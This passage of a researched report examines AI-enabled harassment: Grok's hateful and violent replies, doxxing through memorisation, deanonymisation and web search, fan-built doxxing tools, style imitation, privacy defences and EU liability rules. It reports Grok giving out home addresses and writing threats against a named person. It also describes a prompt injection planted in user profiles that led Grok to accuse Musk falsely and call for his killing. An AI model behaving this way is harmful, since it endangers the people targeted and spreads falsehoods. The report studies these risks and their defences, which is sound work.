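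On this account, Grok's behaviour came from conditioning on posts, not from fine-tuning. The added lines instructed the model to match the thread in its input. Each thread in effect had its own temporary variant of Grok, which could be hostile in a hostile thread and pleasant in one about gardening. xAI could also fix the problem by deleting the added lines, without retraining the model.

This can create a loop inside a single thread. Suppose one user posts something hostile and Grok replies in kind. When a second user tags Grok, its input may include the first post, its own hostile reply and the second user's post. The fourth link, from readers back to the model, then takes minutes instead of a round of training. xAI's statement describes this kind of reinforcement, but without scores for successive replies it is impossible to tell whether Grok only matched users' hostility or exceeded it.

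### Were users to blame?

Musk's explanation, that people had manipulated an over-eager bot, covers only some of the replies. Engadget notes that Grok made Nazi references without prompting in some cases. *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". The reply about the surname supports his criticism, since the user had only asked who was in a picture.

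The instruction to be blunt explains that reply better than manipulation does, because the instruction also applied to innocent questions. But it didn't mention Jews, so the model must have picked up the antisemitic meme it used either in training or from posts in its input. Musk came close to conceding this on 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025). He wrote that he had spent several hours on Grok's instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Even if xAI is right that the model hadn't changed that week, the model could still have supplied the hateful content.

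In May, Grok had also begun bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about subjects such as baseball and taxes. Users' posts had little to do with it, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A company can therefore push its bot towards extremist subjects even when users don't steer it there.

Some observers suspected that xAI had retrained the model. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read reports speculation that the training data included the "divisive facts" Musk had collected from users in June, and a separate suggestion that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. Read argues that new instructions alone don't usually change a chatbot's personality so completely, and his own theory is that Grok was trying to imitate Musk. Training on the June replies would have been much closer to community tuning, because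 users' posts would have influenced the model's weights. No public evidence shows that this had happened by 8 July. xAI said that its other services using Grok models were unaffected, whereas a retrained model should have misbehaved in private chats as well.

Instructions can move Grok's politics. The New York Times gave it 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, changes to the instructions had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. FlowingData (2025) reports that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An audit of Grok's post explanations also traced a slant on abortion to one sentence in its instructions. Neither test used the three lines xAI blamed,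 so the results make xAI's account more plausible but don't confirm it.

For the two road forums, the Grok case is evidence of a risk in tools that read recent posts, but much weaker evidence about tools trained on them. Grok served the whole of X, so there were no separate community variants to compare. There is also no public count of how many replies were hateful that day, or of how often a user in those threads had been hateful first.

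### How often Grok was abusive

The best figures come from *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of the bot's replies, or 0.09%, as obscene, insulting, sexually explicit or otherwise toxic. Three people then read all 366 to see what had led to the toxicity.

In most cases, either the user asked Grok to play a character or Grok mirrored the user's tone. One user wanted a message of condolence translated in the style of Snoop Dogg, with swearing. Another swore at Grok and got a correct explanation, full of similar language, of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. xAI blamed this mirroring on the old instructions, but a milder form seems to have existed for months. One of the flagged insults refers to 17 March as "today", almost four months before the faulty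 update.

The 0.09% figure is probably too low. The classifier found no threats or attacks on people's identity in the sample, even though the period included 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that X may have removed the worst replies before they collected their data. A low average is also a poor measure of one person's experience when most of the abuse is aimed at that person.

### Will Stancil and the crowd

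Will Stancil is a lawyer and political commentator who ran for the Minnesota House in 2024 and often argues with racists on X. On 8 July, users began asking Grok for violent text about him. The replies described sexual assault and murder, and some gave instructions for getting through his front door. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025) that Stancil had counted hundreds of replies by the end of the day. Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. Such instructions can frighten someone even without an address, though Grok has disclosed addresses in other cases.

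Stancil asked the bot why it was now writing things it had refused to write two days before. It attributed this to Musk's recent changes. The reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model normally has no record of changes to its own software. The timing is more useful, since a refusal on about 6 July and compliance on 8 July would fit an update on the night of 7 July, although xAI had also changed the published instructions that weekend.

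The people making the requests unnerved Stancil most. He described a "reciprocal relationship" between Grok and an extreme community already on X, in which each reply made people want something more violent, and he called it a "feeding frenzy". This is one man's account of his own harassment, but the feature's design makes this kind of escalation easy.

Someone who asks a private chatbot for a violent story about a neighbour has to publish it themselves. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) points out that when users tag Grok in a thread, the request, the output and its spread can all be part of one interaction. Everyone reading the thread can see which wording worked and ask for something worse. Any threat also appears under Grok's name, so a user can prompt it without writing it. Hundreds of requests can add up to harassment, even if each user thinks of their own as a joke.

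Yannic Kilcher had thought GPT-4chan unsuitable for attacks on particular people because it was hard to direct at a target. Grok was easy to direct because assistants are built to follow instructions, which can make them more useful to a mob than a model trained to write like its members.

However, Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts got 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations. Tagging Grok may also protect people from abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections of false claims, half of them made through Grok. Within a day, 72% of the corrections that people made themselves had drawn a personal attack, compared with none of those made through Grok. The study was observational, so people who tagged Grok may also have chosen calmer threads or words.

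### Presidents and ministers

The pro-government Turkish channel A Haber reported that Grok, while answering users' questions, had posted vulgarities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother, according to The Independent's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Other replies insulted Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. On 9 July an Ankara court responded by ordering about 50 posts blocked. Several outlets called this a ban on Grok, but people in Turkey could still use the bot, as Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) explains.

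Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and courts there have used the charge against journalists. The order therefore doesn't show that the posts harassed or harmed Erdoğan. In September another court order targeted Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order, but *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported that the authorities had not yet applied it.

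On 10 March 2026 a pensioner asked Grok to "roast" the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, in vulgar language, and shared the result. According to Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026), the post was obscene and sexist, and ended with an offer of something more extreme or a different target. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint, and prosecutors in Bern opened an investigation into insult and defamation.

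Roasts had been a normal use of the bot for at least a year. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 requests and replies from spring 2025, illustrates humour with a user who asked for a roast based on their own posts. If the user names someone else, the same request produces abuse of a person who never agreed to it. Grok's closing question then makes a harsher insult even easier to request.

### What changed afterwards

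xAI deleted the old instructions, added monitoring and tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong. It also told Grok to treat viewpoints from X users as biased, as well as those from the media. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the new instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided there was solid evidence for them.

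Within days of the incident, Grok 4 was giving its surname as "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and repeated the meme it found there, according to an explanation from xAI quoted in Willison (2025). The bot's old posts had shaped what people wrote online, which then shaped its new answers, again without any training. xAI told Grok not to rely on the web or X for questions about its own identity.

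The same weakness has since affected Grok's replies about Musk. Grok once praised him so absurdly that xAI limited the bot's use of older posts by Musk and the company, Particle.news reported in *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*. In August 2026, users planted text in their profiles that led Grok to accuse Musk falsely of a serious crime and to call for his killing, according to InternetUA (2026). This technique, called prompt injection, still worked more than a year after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the earlier replies.

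Users also continued to get abusive content from Grok by asking for it. In early 2026 they had it make sexualised images of real women and children. That March others asked for "vulgar" comments and got racist attacks on Islam and Hinduism, as Harris (2026) reported in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. Many of those posts disappeared, but LBC found no announcement of new safeguards against such requests. In October Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, acknowledged improvements in X's response to illegal hate but was still concerned about how X handled it, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

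Some later restrictions reduced the number of people who could use Grok this way. In January 2026, X limited image generation to paying users. Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist, told Fortune (2026) that this was "a blunt instrument" that didn't address the root of the problem. Landymore reported in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* that Grok also stopped taking questions from free users around March. That should make it harder for hundreds of casual users to pile on to someone like Stancil, but a paying user could still ask for an insult like the one about Keller-Sutter.

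## Doxxing: how a model can expose a named person

Abuse of a named person becomes more dangerous when it includes their home address. A language model can supply an address or another identifying detail in three ways. It can repeat what it memorised from its training posts, infer who wrote a set of pseudonymous posts from clues in them, or look the person up on the web. Only memorisation depends on tuning the model on a community's posts, and a capable general model can do the other two.

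### Why repeated details stick

During fine-tuning, a model predicts ordinary words mostly from its general knowledge of language. But the rest of a sentence gives few clues to the digits of a phone number, so the model can get much better at predicting them only by memorising them. One copy of a number usually changes the weights very little. If 20 members of the drivers' forum post a councillor's number, every copy shifts the weights in the same direction, and each further pass through the archive repeats all 20 shifts. Those 20 posts would be a negligible part of a base model's training text, but they make up 0.4% of an archive of 5,000 posts.

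A moderate increase in the model's certainty about each digit can then expose the whole number. Suppose the model gives the right digit a probability of 50% at each of ten places. If the software picks digits at random according to the model's probabilities, it produces the full number about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per digit, it does so about 35% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely digit, any probability above 50% at each place is enough to produce the full number every time.

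Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models can memorise text that appears only once in their training data. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models reproduce a sequence more often when the data contains more copies of it, as *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) recounts.

### How much tuned models leak

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated 1 to 50 times, in the data used to tune four small models. They then gave each model the words that came just before a planted address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

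The models leaked more values when the training data contained more copies of each. In one test, which used the same 50 values at every copy count, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) leaked none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after 50. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) leaked 16.4% at five copies and 94.7% at 20. Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) leaked almost nothing up to ten copies but 61.7% at 50. Each model made three passes through the data, so a value with ten copies appeared 30 times in training.

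These rates probably overstate the risk for a forum. Almost half of the other training examples taught the models to list personal details, and the planted examples came with an instruction to fill in a missing private field. A forum's variant learns to write posts, and its users would rarely type the exact words that preceded someone's number. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that such cues in the prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation. But more persistent attempts might have recovered more.

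Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a much weaker link between repetition and memorization. They tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries and tried to extract people's names. In the smallest Llama model, the number of times a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

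Names are a poor test of memorisation, though, because a model can guess common ones. Given the preceding text and a name's first letter, the untuned Llama completed 25 names correctly and the tuned one 91, but both totals covered only 15 different names. In a larger, 8-billion-weight Llama, tuning reduced the total from 83 to 48. In addition, the names appeared only in the records used as input, not in the text the models were trained to produce. A model tuned on posts is trained to produce every word in them, so the results for phone numbers and email addresses are closer to what a forum should expect.

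The effect of model size is unclear. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that smaller programming models leaked more of their tuning data than larger ones, which would be a problem for hobbyists who tune small models. In the hospital tests, the larger models produced more names even before tuning, but tuning didn't consistently increase the number.

Memorisation can cause harm that nobody intended. A member who asks a variant only for a rude reply about the councillor might also get her address and publish it without checking. This can happen even if a moderator has since deleted the post the address came from. But a memorised address is less useful than a web search to someone determined to find her, because it may be out of date or belong to someone else.

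### Linking a pseudonym to a person

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well language models can match a pseudonymous account to a person, or to another account by the same person. They reported precision, the share of the system's matches that are right, and recall, the share of findable people that it correctly finds. A cautious system can reach high precision by staying silent when it is unsure, at the cost of recall. These are the results at 99% precision:

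| What the system had to match | Candidates | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | about 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Reddit users' earlier comments with their later ones, with a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third |
| Users' posts in r/movies with their posts in smaller film subreddits | 9,781 | 2.8% |

On the LinkedIn test, an older method designed for film ratings reached a recall of 0.1%. The paper isn't fully consistent about its own system's recall, which it also gives as 33.0% for the same number of candidates and the same precision. Even the lower figure is a very large improvement over the older method.

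A larger pool of candidates gives people little protection. On the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Writing less helps more, since among the film fans, recall at the same precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most pseudonymous people, even after the researchers removed names and links for the test. Every profile also had a match among the candidates, which an attacker can't count on. Suppose that only one account in 100 has a match, and that wrong matches stay as rare as in the LinkedIn test, at just under 0.5% of attempts. Out of 10,000 accounts, the system would identify about 45 people correctly and name the wrong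 person about 45 times.

Lermen and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents that could search the web. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from profiles stripped of direct identifiers and named the wrong person 25 times, at $1–4 per profile. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some details. The agent gave a name for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged nine of those answers correct but couldn't fully verify them.

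Weaker forms of inference are already available to the public. 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes a website that collects a person's YouTube comments and uses AI to guess where that person lives, which languages they speak and what their politics are. The developer says the tool is for police, but anyone can sign up.

A cyclist who has posted under a nickname for years, mentioning her employer, her children's school and her route to work, is therefore much easier to identify than she was a few years ago. A model could identify her from the forum's archive without being tuned on it.

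### Addresses found by web search

In late November 2025 Dave Portnoy, founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports, posted a picture on X of his vandalised front lawn, with no address visible. A user who liked the mailbox asked Grok where it was, and Grok replied with a street address in Florida. X counted more than 1.3 million views of the reply, according to Wilkins in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*. The yard at that address looked the same on Google Street View, and earlier reporting confirmed the town, but Wilkins allows that the house might not be Portnoy's, in which case Grok would have drawn attention to a stranger's home.

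Portnoy is famous, so his address may have been unusually easy to find. Futurism then tested the free web version of Grok on 33 people who aren't public figures, often typing little more than a name and the word "address". Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok gave ten correct, current home addresses, seven that had once been correct, and four correct work addresses. In a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often as a list of those with similar names. It flatly refused only once. It often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked.

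Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The reporters also don't explain how they chose the names. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* lists the disclosures as an AI incident, but the entry is based on press coverage of the same findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, citing privacy. xAI's terms of service forbid violating a person's privacy. The company didn't respond to Futurism's request for comment.

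Grok didn't need to have memorised any of these addresses. Futurism's screenshots show some of them credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. In *Dear Chatbots*, Justin Sherman (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, writes that abusers have for decades used brokers to find people, sometimes to murder them. Getting a public record from a filing cabinet takes time and a visit, but a broker links the record to a name and sells it for a few dollars. Sherman blames the brokers for selling the data, but he also wants chatbot companies to stop making it easier to use. He criticises the chatbot companies for lobbying for the right to collect anything "publicly available".

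Sherman also asked four other chatbots for "someone's home address", and all of them refused. This was a weak test because he didn't name anyone. He then asked where else he could find an address. Gemini listed specific people-search sites, while ChatGPT described the kinds of source and named ten brokers when he asked for them. A chatbot that refuses to give an address but explains where to buy it only briefly delays the person looking for it.

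Some assistants suggest a search before anyone asks. In *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, Dupré (2026) describes how Meta AI began prompting a woman to look into her own family after she shared a video of herself singing with her daughter.

Agents can now find out much more about a named person than an address. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query online. It did as well as professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost, reportedly $16 against nearly $300. The agent also wrote longer dossiers on about 140 people, for around $100 each. The 89 who read theirs in full rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close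 to them. The dossiers occasionally included a home address, and one revealed an affair.

The low price matters more than the model's skill, because a good investigator could always find this kind of information. At $100 each, dossiers on 50 regulars of the cyclists' forum would cost $5,000. Few annoyed drivers would pay that, but an organised group might, and the price is likely to fall.

### A forum that built its own doxxing tools

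No one has publicly documented a case of doxxing by a text model that a community had tuned on its posts or votes. The closest case comes from Soyjak.party, an imageboard known for harassment campaigns. Its users have developed several AI doxxing tools since October 2025, according to *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* by Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe sites. The company found that the tools draw on databases of stolen account information and that users have combined old fragments of data to identify new targets.

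Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, adds that the developers connected existing language models to leaked data and search services rather than training a model from scratch. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals. It also found mentions of the tools on another harassment forum, Kiwi Farms, and in a Discord channel.

One developer asked members to report faults and suggest improvements. Members tried the tool on real people, and the developer added the features they wanted. Their feedback changed ordinary software, not a model's weights. Fine-tuning a model on the forum's archive would have added little, because the archive can't contain an address that no member has posted.

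Members warned that the models sometimes invent details or mix up people with similar names. These errors can still do serious damage, since harassers may turn up at the wrong house.

### Imitating one person

Someone can also target a person by fine-tuning a model to copy that person's writing style. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) draws on experiments that tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on individuals' emails. On a standard measure of overlapping phrases, models tuned on about 75 emails matched a person's style roughly as well as models tuned on hundreds. Human judges rated more than half of the models' emails as genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. The tuning takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200.

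To show the danger, Iofinova and colleagues tuned models on the emails of two people from the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron. The models then wrote messages in which these people confessed to stealing cash from a friend's wallet. A fake confession in a forum member's usual style could do more harm than an insult, and a prolific member's posts would supply far more than 75 examples.

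The result from the human judges is less alarming than it sounds. Suspicious judges also reject some real emails, so the figure means little without the rate for real ones. A friend of the writer might also notice mistakes that a stranger would miss. However, text is harder to authenticate than video, and a short post has too few words to carry a reliable watermark.

### Defences and their costs

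The most direct defence against memorisation is to remove personal details before training. Software can recognise most email addresses and phone numbers by their format, but names are harder to find. Szep and colleagues combined pattern-matching, a language model and manual checks to find them in the hospital records, which would be a lot of work for a volunteer moderator. Removing every name would also stop the drivers' tool from discussing how a councillor voted, so a forum might prefer to remove only contact details.

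Deduplication, or deleting repeated text, takes fewer resources. But deleting identical posts won't help if 20 members each write their own sentence around the same phone number. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* tests a version that removes examples with repeated email addresses, and a forum could treat phone numbers and street addresses the same way. It would lose some posts, but a phone number or address that appears once is much less likely to leak than one that appears ten times.

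Other defences change the training. Gradient clipping limits how much any one training example can change the model's weights. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, it cut Llama's leakage from 64.4% to almost nothing with ten copies in the training data, but with 50 copies Llama still leaked every value. Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping than without it.

Differentially private training uses random noise as well as clipping. With it, none of the four models leaked a planted value in 9,600 attempts, but Llama and VaultGemma became much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%. VaultGemma, whose original training already included this protection, fell from 54% to 32%, about what guessing among three answers would give.

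The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than that perfect score suggests. Under a setting called ε, one training example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance. At ε = 5, the main value in the experiment, that factor is about 148. If 50 examples contain the same phone number, their combined limit is e^250, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why the number stayed hidden in these tests. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) also notes that most such methods protect single records, while many uses require protection for a person.

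Less demanding methods may be good enough for a forum. *TRAP* (2026) adds a penalty for memorisation during training and doesn't require anyone to mark sensitive words. In tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, it reduced the worst leakage with little loss of performance. Szep and colleagues got their most consistent results from methods applied after fine-tuning, such as preference training that rewards a model for masking personal details. These methods work only if the person running the model chooses to keep them in place.

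None of this protects pseudonymous writers, because the clues are in their posts, not in the model. Lermen and colleagues point out that the only generally effective protection for older kinds of anonymised data was to withhold it, but people visit a forum to read its posts. A forum could restrict bulk downloads of its archive, but this would also hinder honest researchers and wouldn't remove the copies that already exist.

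Refusals are the main defence against doxxing by search, and the contrast between Grok and its competitors suggests that refusals stop casual requests. They also hinder people with good reasons to look someone up, such as a lawyer serving court papers, and a person who is refused an address can still buy it from a data broker. Refusals work badly against impersonation, because a request to write a confession looks the same whether it comes from the person confessing or from an enemy. When Iofinova and colleagues asked five models for the wallet confession, only Claude didn't write it.

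## Who answers for a tuned model: marketplaces, law and community rules

Privacy defences work only if somebody maintains them, and with a tuned model it is often unclear who should. Suppose the two road forums are in an EU city. A volunteer on the drivers' forum downloads a base model, trains an adapter on the forum's archive and uploads the adapter to a hosting site. The forum's administrator connects it to a button that drafts replies. A member presses the button and publishes a draft that insults a councillor and gives her home address.

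The developer, the volunteer, the hosting site, the administrator and the member could each have done something to prevent that post. The volunteer was probably best placed to keep the address out, by removing contact details before training, but has hardly any duties under the EU's AI Act.

### The developer and the volunteer

The base model's developer has the most influence before release, when it can choose the licence terms and train the model to refuse abusive requests. The European Commission (2025) accepts that an open-source licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights. But tuning can weaken the model's refusals, and a developer can't enforce its licence against a forum it doesn't know about.

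The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a model or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious harm to public safety or fundamental rights across the EU.

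Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. In its guidelines, the European Commission limits this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

### How far an adapter falls below the threshold

For most language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as

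C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. One of the worked examples is a model with 1.54 billion weights trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is about 5.5 × 10^22.

Say the drivers' archive holds 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, and the volunteer trains on it three times. That makes 30 million tokens, and the tuning takes

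6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^17

operations, or one 200,000th of the threshold. The formula even overstates the figure for an adapter, because training one skips the calculations that would change the original weights.

The number of weights cancels out when the original and the modification use the same formula, so the test depends on the amount of training text. To become a provider, the volunteer would have to train this model on more than 6 trillion tokens. Even if every weekly retraining counted towards one total, the forum would take almost 4,000 years to reach that amount. A single pass through the 134.5 million posts in the /pol/ archive, at an assumed 50 tokens each, would reach about a 900th of the threshold.

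A volunteer who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary model, which is still more than 100,000 times what the adapter needs.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that people who fine-tune models become providers only in exceptional cases, and presents this as support for innovation. A reasonable argument for the rule is that few hobbyists could cope with a large company's paperwork. But the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show how much its behaviour changed. Hawkins and colleagues found that a little harmless data can be enough to make a model far more toxic.

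The threshold isn't absolute. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment of what counts as a "significant change", and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A small but dangerous modification could therefore, in principle, count as a significant change.

But lowering the threshold might achieve little. A modifier who crosses it must document only the changes and the new training data, and open-source releases are exempt from part of this duty. None of these rules clearly requires anyone to check whether a variant insults people or repeats their addresses. The Act also defines putting a model on the market as supplying it commercially, even if for free, so a true hobbyist may fall outside the rules.

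### The hosting site

Hosting the adapter doesn't make the site its provider. In the European Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains the provider. The site's main duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has general rules for online platforms and stricter ones for the very largest (Peers, 2026). Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it does. That rule works better for posts than for adapters. An adapter is a file of numbers that a moderator can't read like a post, and it may produce someone's address only in reply to certain prompts.

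Much therefore depends on the sites' own rules. Hugging Face can restrict or remove a model, as it did with GPT-4chan, and encourages uploaders to name the base model, the training data and the licence. Civitai is the most active site for sharing open image models, and its published safety rules prohibit some models, including those that depict real people.

Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, showed a guideline based on Civitai's rules to 19 people in the United States who make image models, nearly all as a hobby. Twelve wanted sites to act firmly against models capable of serious harm, while seven objected to strict rules. The main objection was that creators couldn't be sure their own models were safe, because they had built them on other people's models, sometimes several merged together, and couldn't see what users did after release. One creator discovered that people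 were using his model to make pornography against his wishes. Another said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences want offensive images.

Some of the creators tested their models before release with lists of forbidden words and prompts that users were likely to try. The drivers' volunteer could similarly ask the variant about every local politician and check the replies for contact details. But the creators had no site guideline on how to remove harmful material completely, and one creator said people tend to treat such checks as optional.

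The number of models makes it hard for sites to check them. In *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) analysed more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from Civitai. They found a disproportionate rise in sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and a significant number of models meant to imitate real people.

This evidence applies only partly to text models. Hobbyists tune image and text models with the same kind of adapter, and in both cases responsibility is spread over many people. But an adapter made to imitate one actress often has her name in its title and her face in its sample pictures, so a moderator can recognise it. A forum's adapter is trained on text by thousands of people, and its page wouldn't show that it had memorised a phone number. A ban on depicting real people also makes less sense for text, because a model that couldn't mention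 a councillor would be useless for discussing local politics.

### The forum or platform that offers the tool

The administrator may have more legal duties than the volunteer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who builds a model into a product and offers it in the EU may be the provider of that AI system, even though another company provided the model. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it in a form that software can detect. Open-source software is not exempt, according to Conventus Law, which analysed a draft of the official guidance. A platform that only distributes AI-generated posts isn't responsible for labelling them.

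In their paper on AI-edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law largely fails to cover slanted editing. The table compares their argument with the law as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Provision | Why it may not cover slanted editing | Position since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: documentation of models | It is unclear whether providers must test for slant or disclose it | Still unclear, but fines are possible since 2 August 2026 |
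| AI Act, Article 55: systemic risks of the most powerful models | Slant probably isn't serious enough to count | No clear change, but fines are possible here too |
| AI Act, Annex III: systems intended to influence elections or voting | Platforms don't intend their editing tools for this | Duties postponed by 16 months, to December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50: disclosure of AI content | The duty to label text covers only matters of public interest, with an exception for human review | A separate duty to mark AI text covers many rewrites |
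| DSA, Article 34: systemic risks of very large platforms | Courts might not treat slant as a systemic risk | The regulation doesn't amend the DSA |

Article 50 now covers more of this editing than their argument suggests. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* reports that the final guidelines exempt grammar correction but not paraphrasing that changes meaning, style or structure. Qwen3's rewrite of the post about a woman over 60 as president clearly changed the meaning, so a provider would have to mark it. Many lighter edits would also need marking, because making a post more engaging usually changes its style.

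But a mark shows only that AI was involved, not which way it pushed the writer's opinion, and readers may never see the mark. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that Article 50 requires transparency and doesn't restrict what people use AI for. A tool could therefore mark every post correctly and still shift the opinions in all of them in the same direction.

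The argument about the DSA is more open to challenge. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that biased edits qualify as a systemic risk, partly because disinformation has to be false or misleading. But Article 34 separately lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and doesn't limit these to false content. A regulator could reasonably ask X to assess whether Grok's explanations of posts have such effects. Evidence is the harder problem, since nobody has shown that slanted edits change opinion across a real network. Article 34 also applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it wouldn't cover either road forum.

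The amendment mainly changed who enforces the rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole supervision of AI systems built into very large platforms. It also supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. Grok on X meets both conditions, but the drivers' tool meets neither, so national authorities would normally supervise it. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on talks with companies, so it is uncertain how much supervision changes.

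The amendment also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material, but do not cover slanted text.

A forum could still fall under the election rules. If the drivers tuned their tool expressly to win a referendum on cycle lanes, they could no longer argue that they didn't intend to influence votes. It is less clear who would then answer for the modified system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidance on how responsibility is divided between those who develop a system and those who modify it.

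### The member who publishes the post

The AI Act places few duties on community members. The duty to label text on matters of public interest doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A member who reads a draft and publishes it under their own name may well qualify for this exception, but an automatic bot like GPT-4chan would not. Purely personal use is also exempt, though Conventus Law warns that this exemption is narrow. Under the draft guidance, it didn't cover a person who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies.

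Publishing the address is a matter for criminal law. Several countries have recently created specific offences for doxxing, with different tests:

| Law | What it prohibits | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Criminal Code, Article 285d (2024) | Obtaining or spreading identifying details in order to frighten someone, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work | 2 years |
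| Australia, Criminal Code, section 474.17C (2024) | Publishing personal details online in a way that reasonable people would regard as menacing or harassing | 6 years |
| Germany, Criminal Code, section 126a (2021) | Spreading personal details in a way suited and intended to expose someone to certain crimes, such as violence | 2 years, or 3 if the details weren't publicly available |

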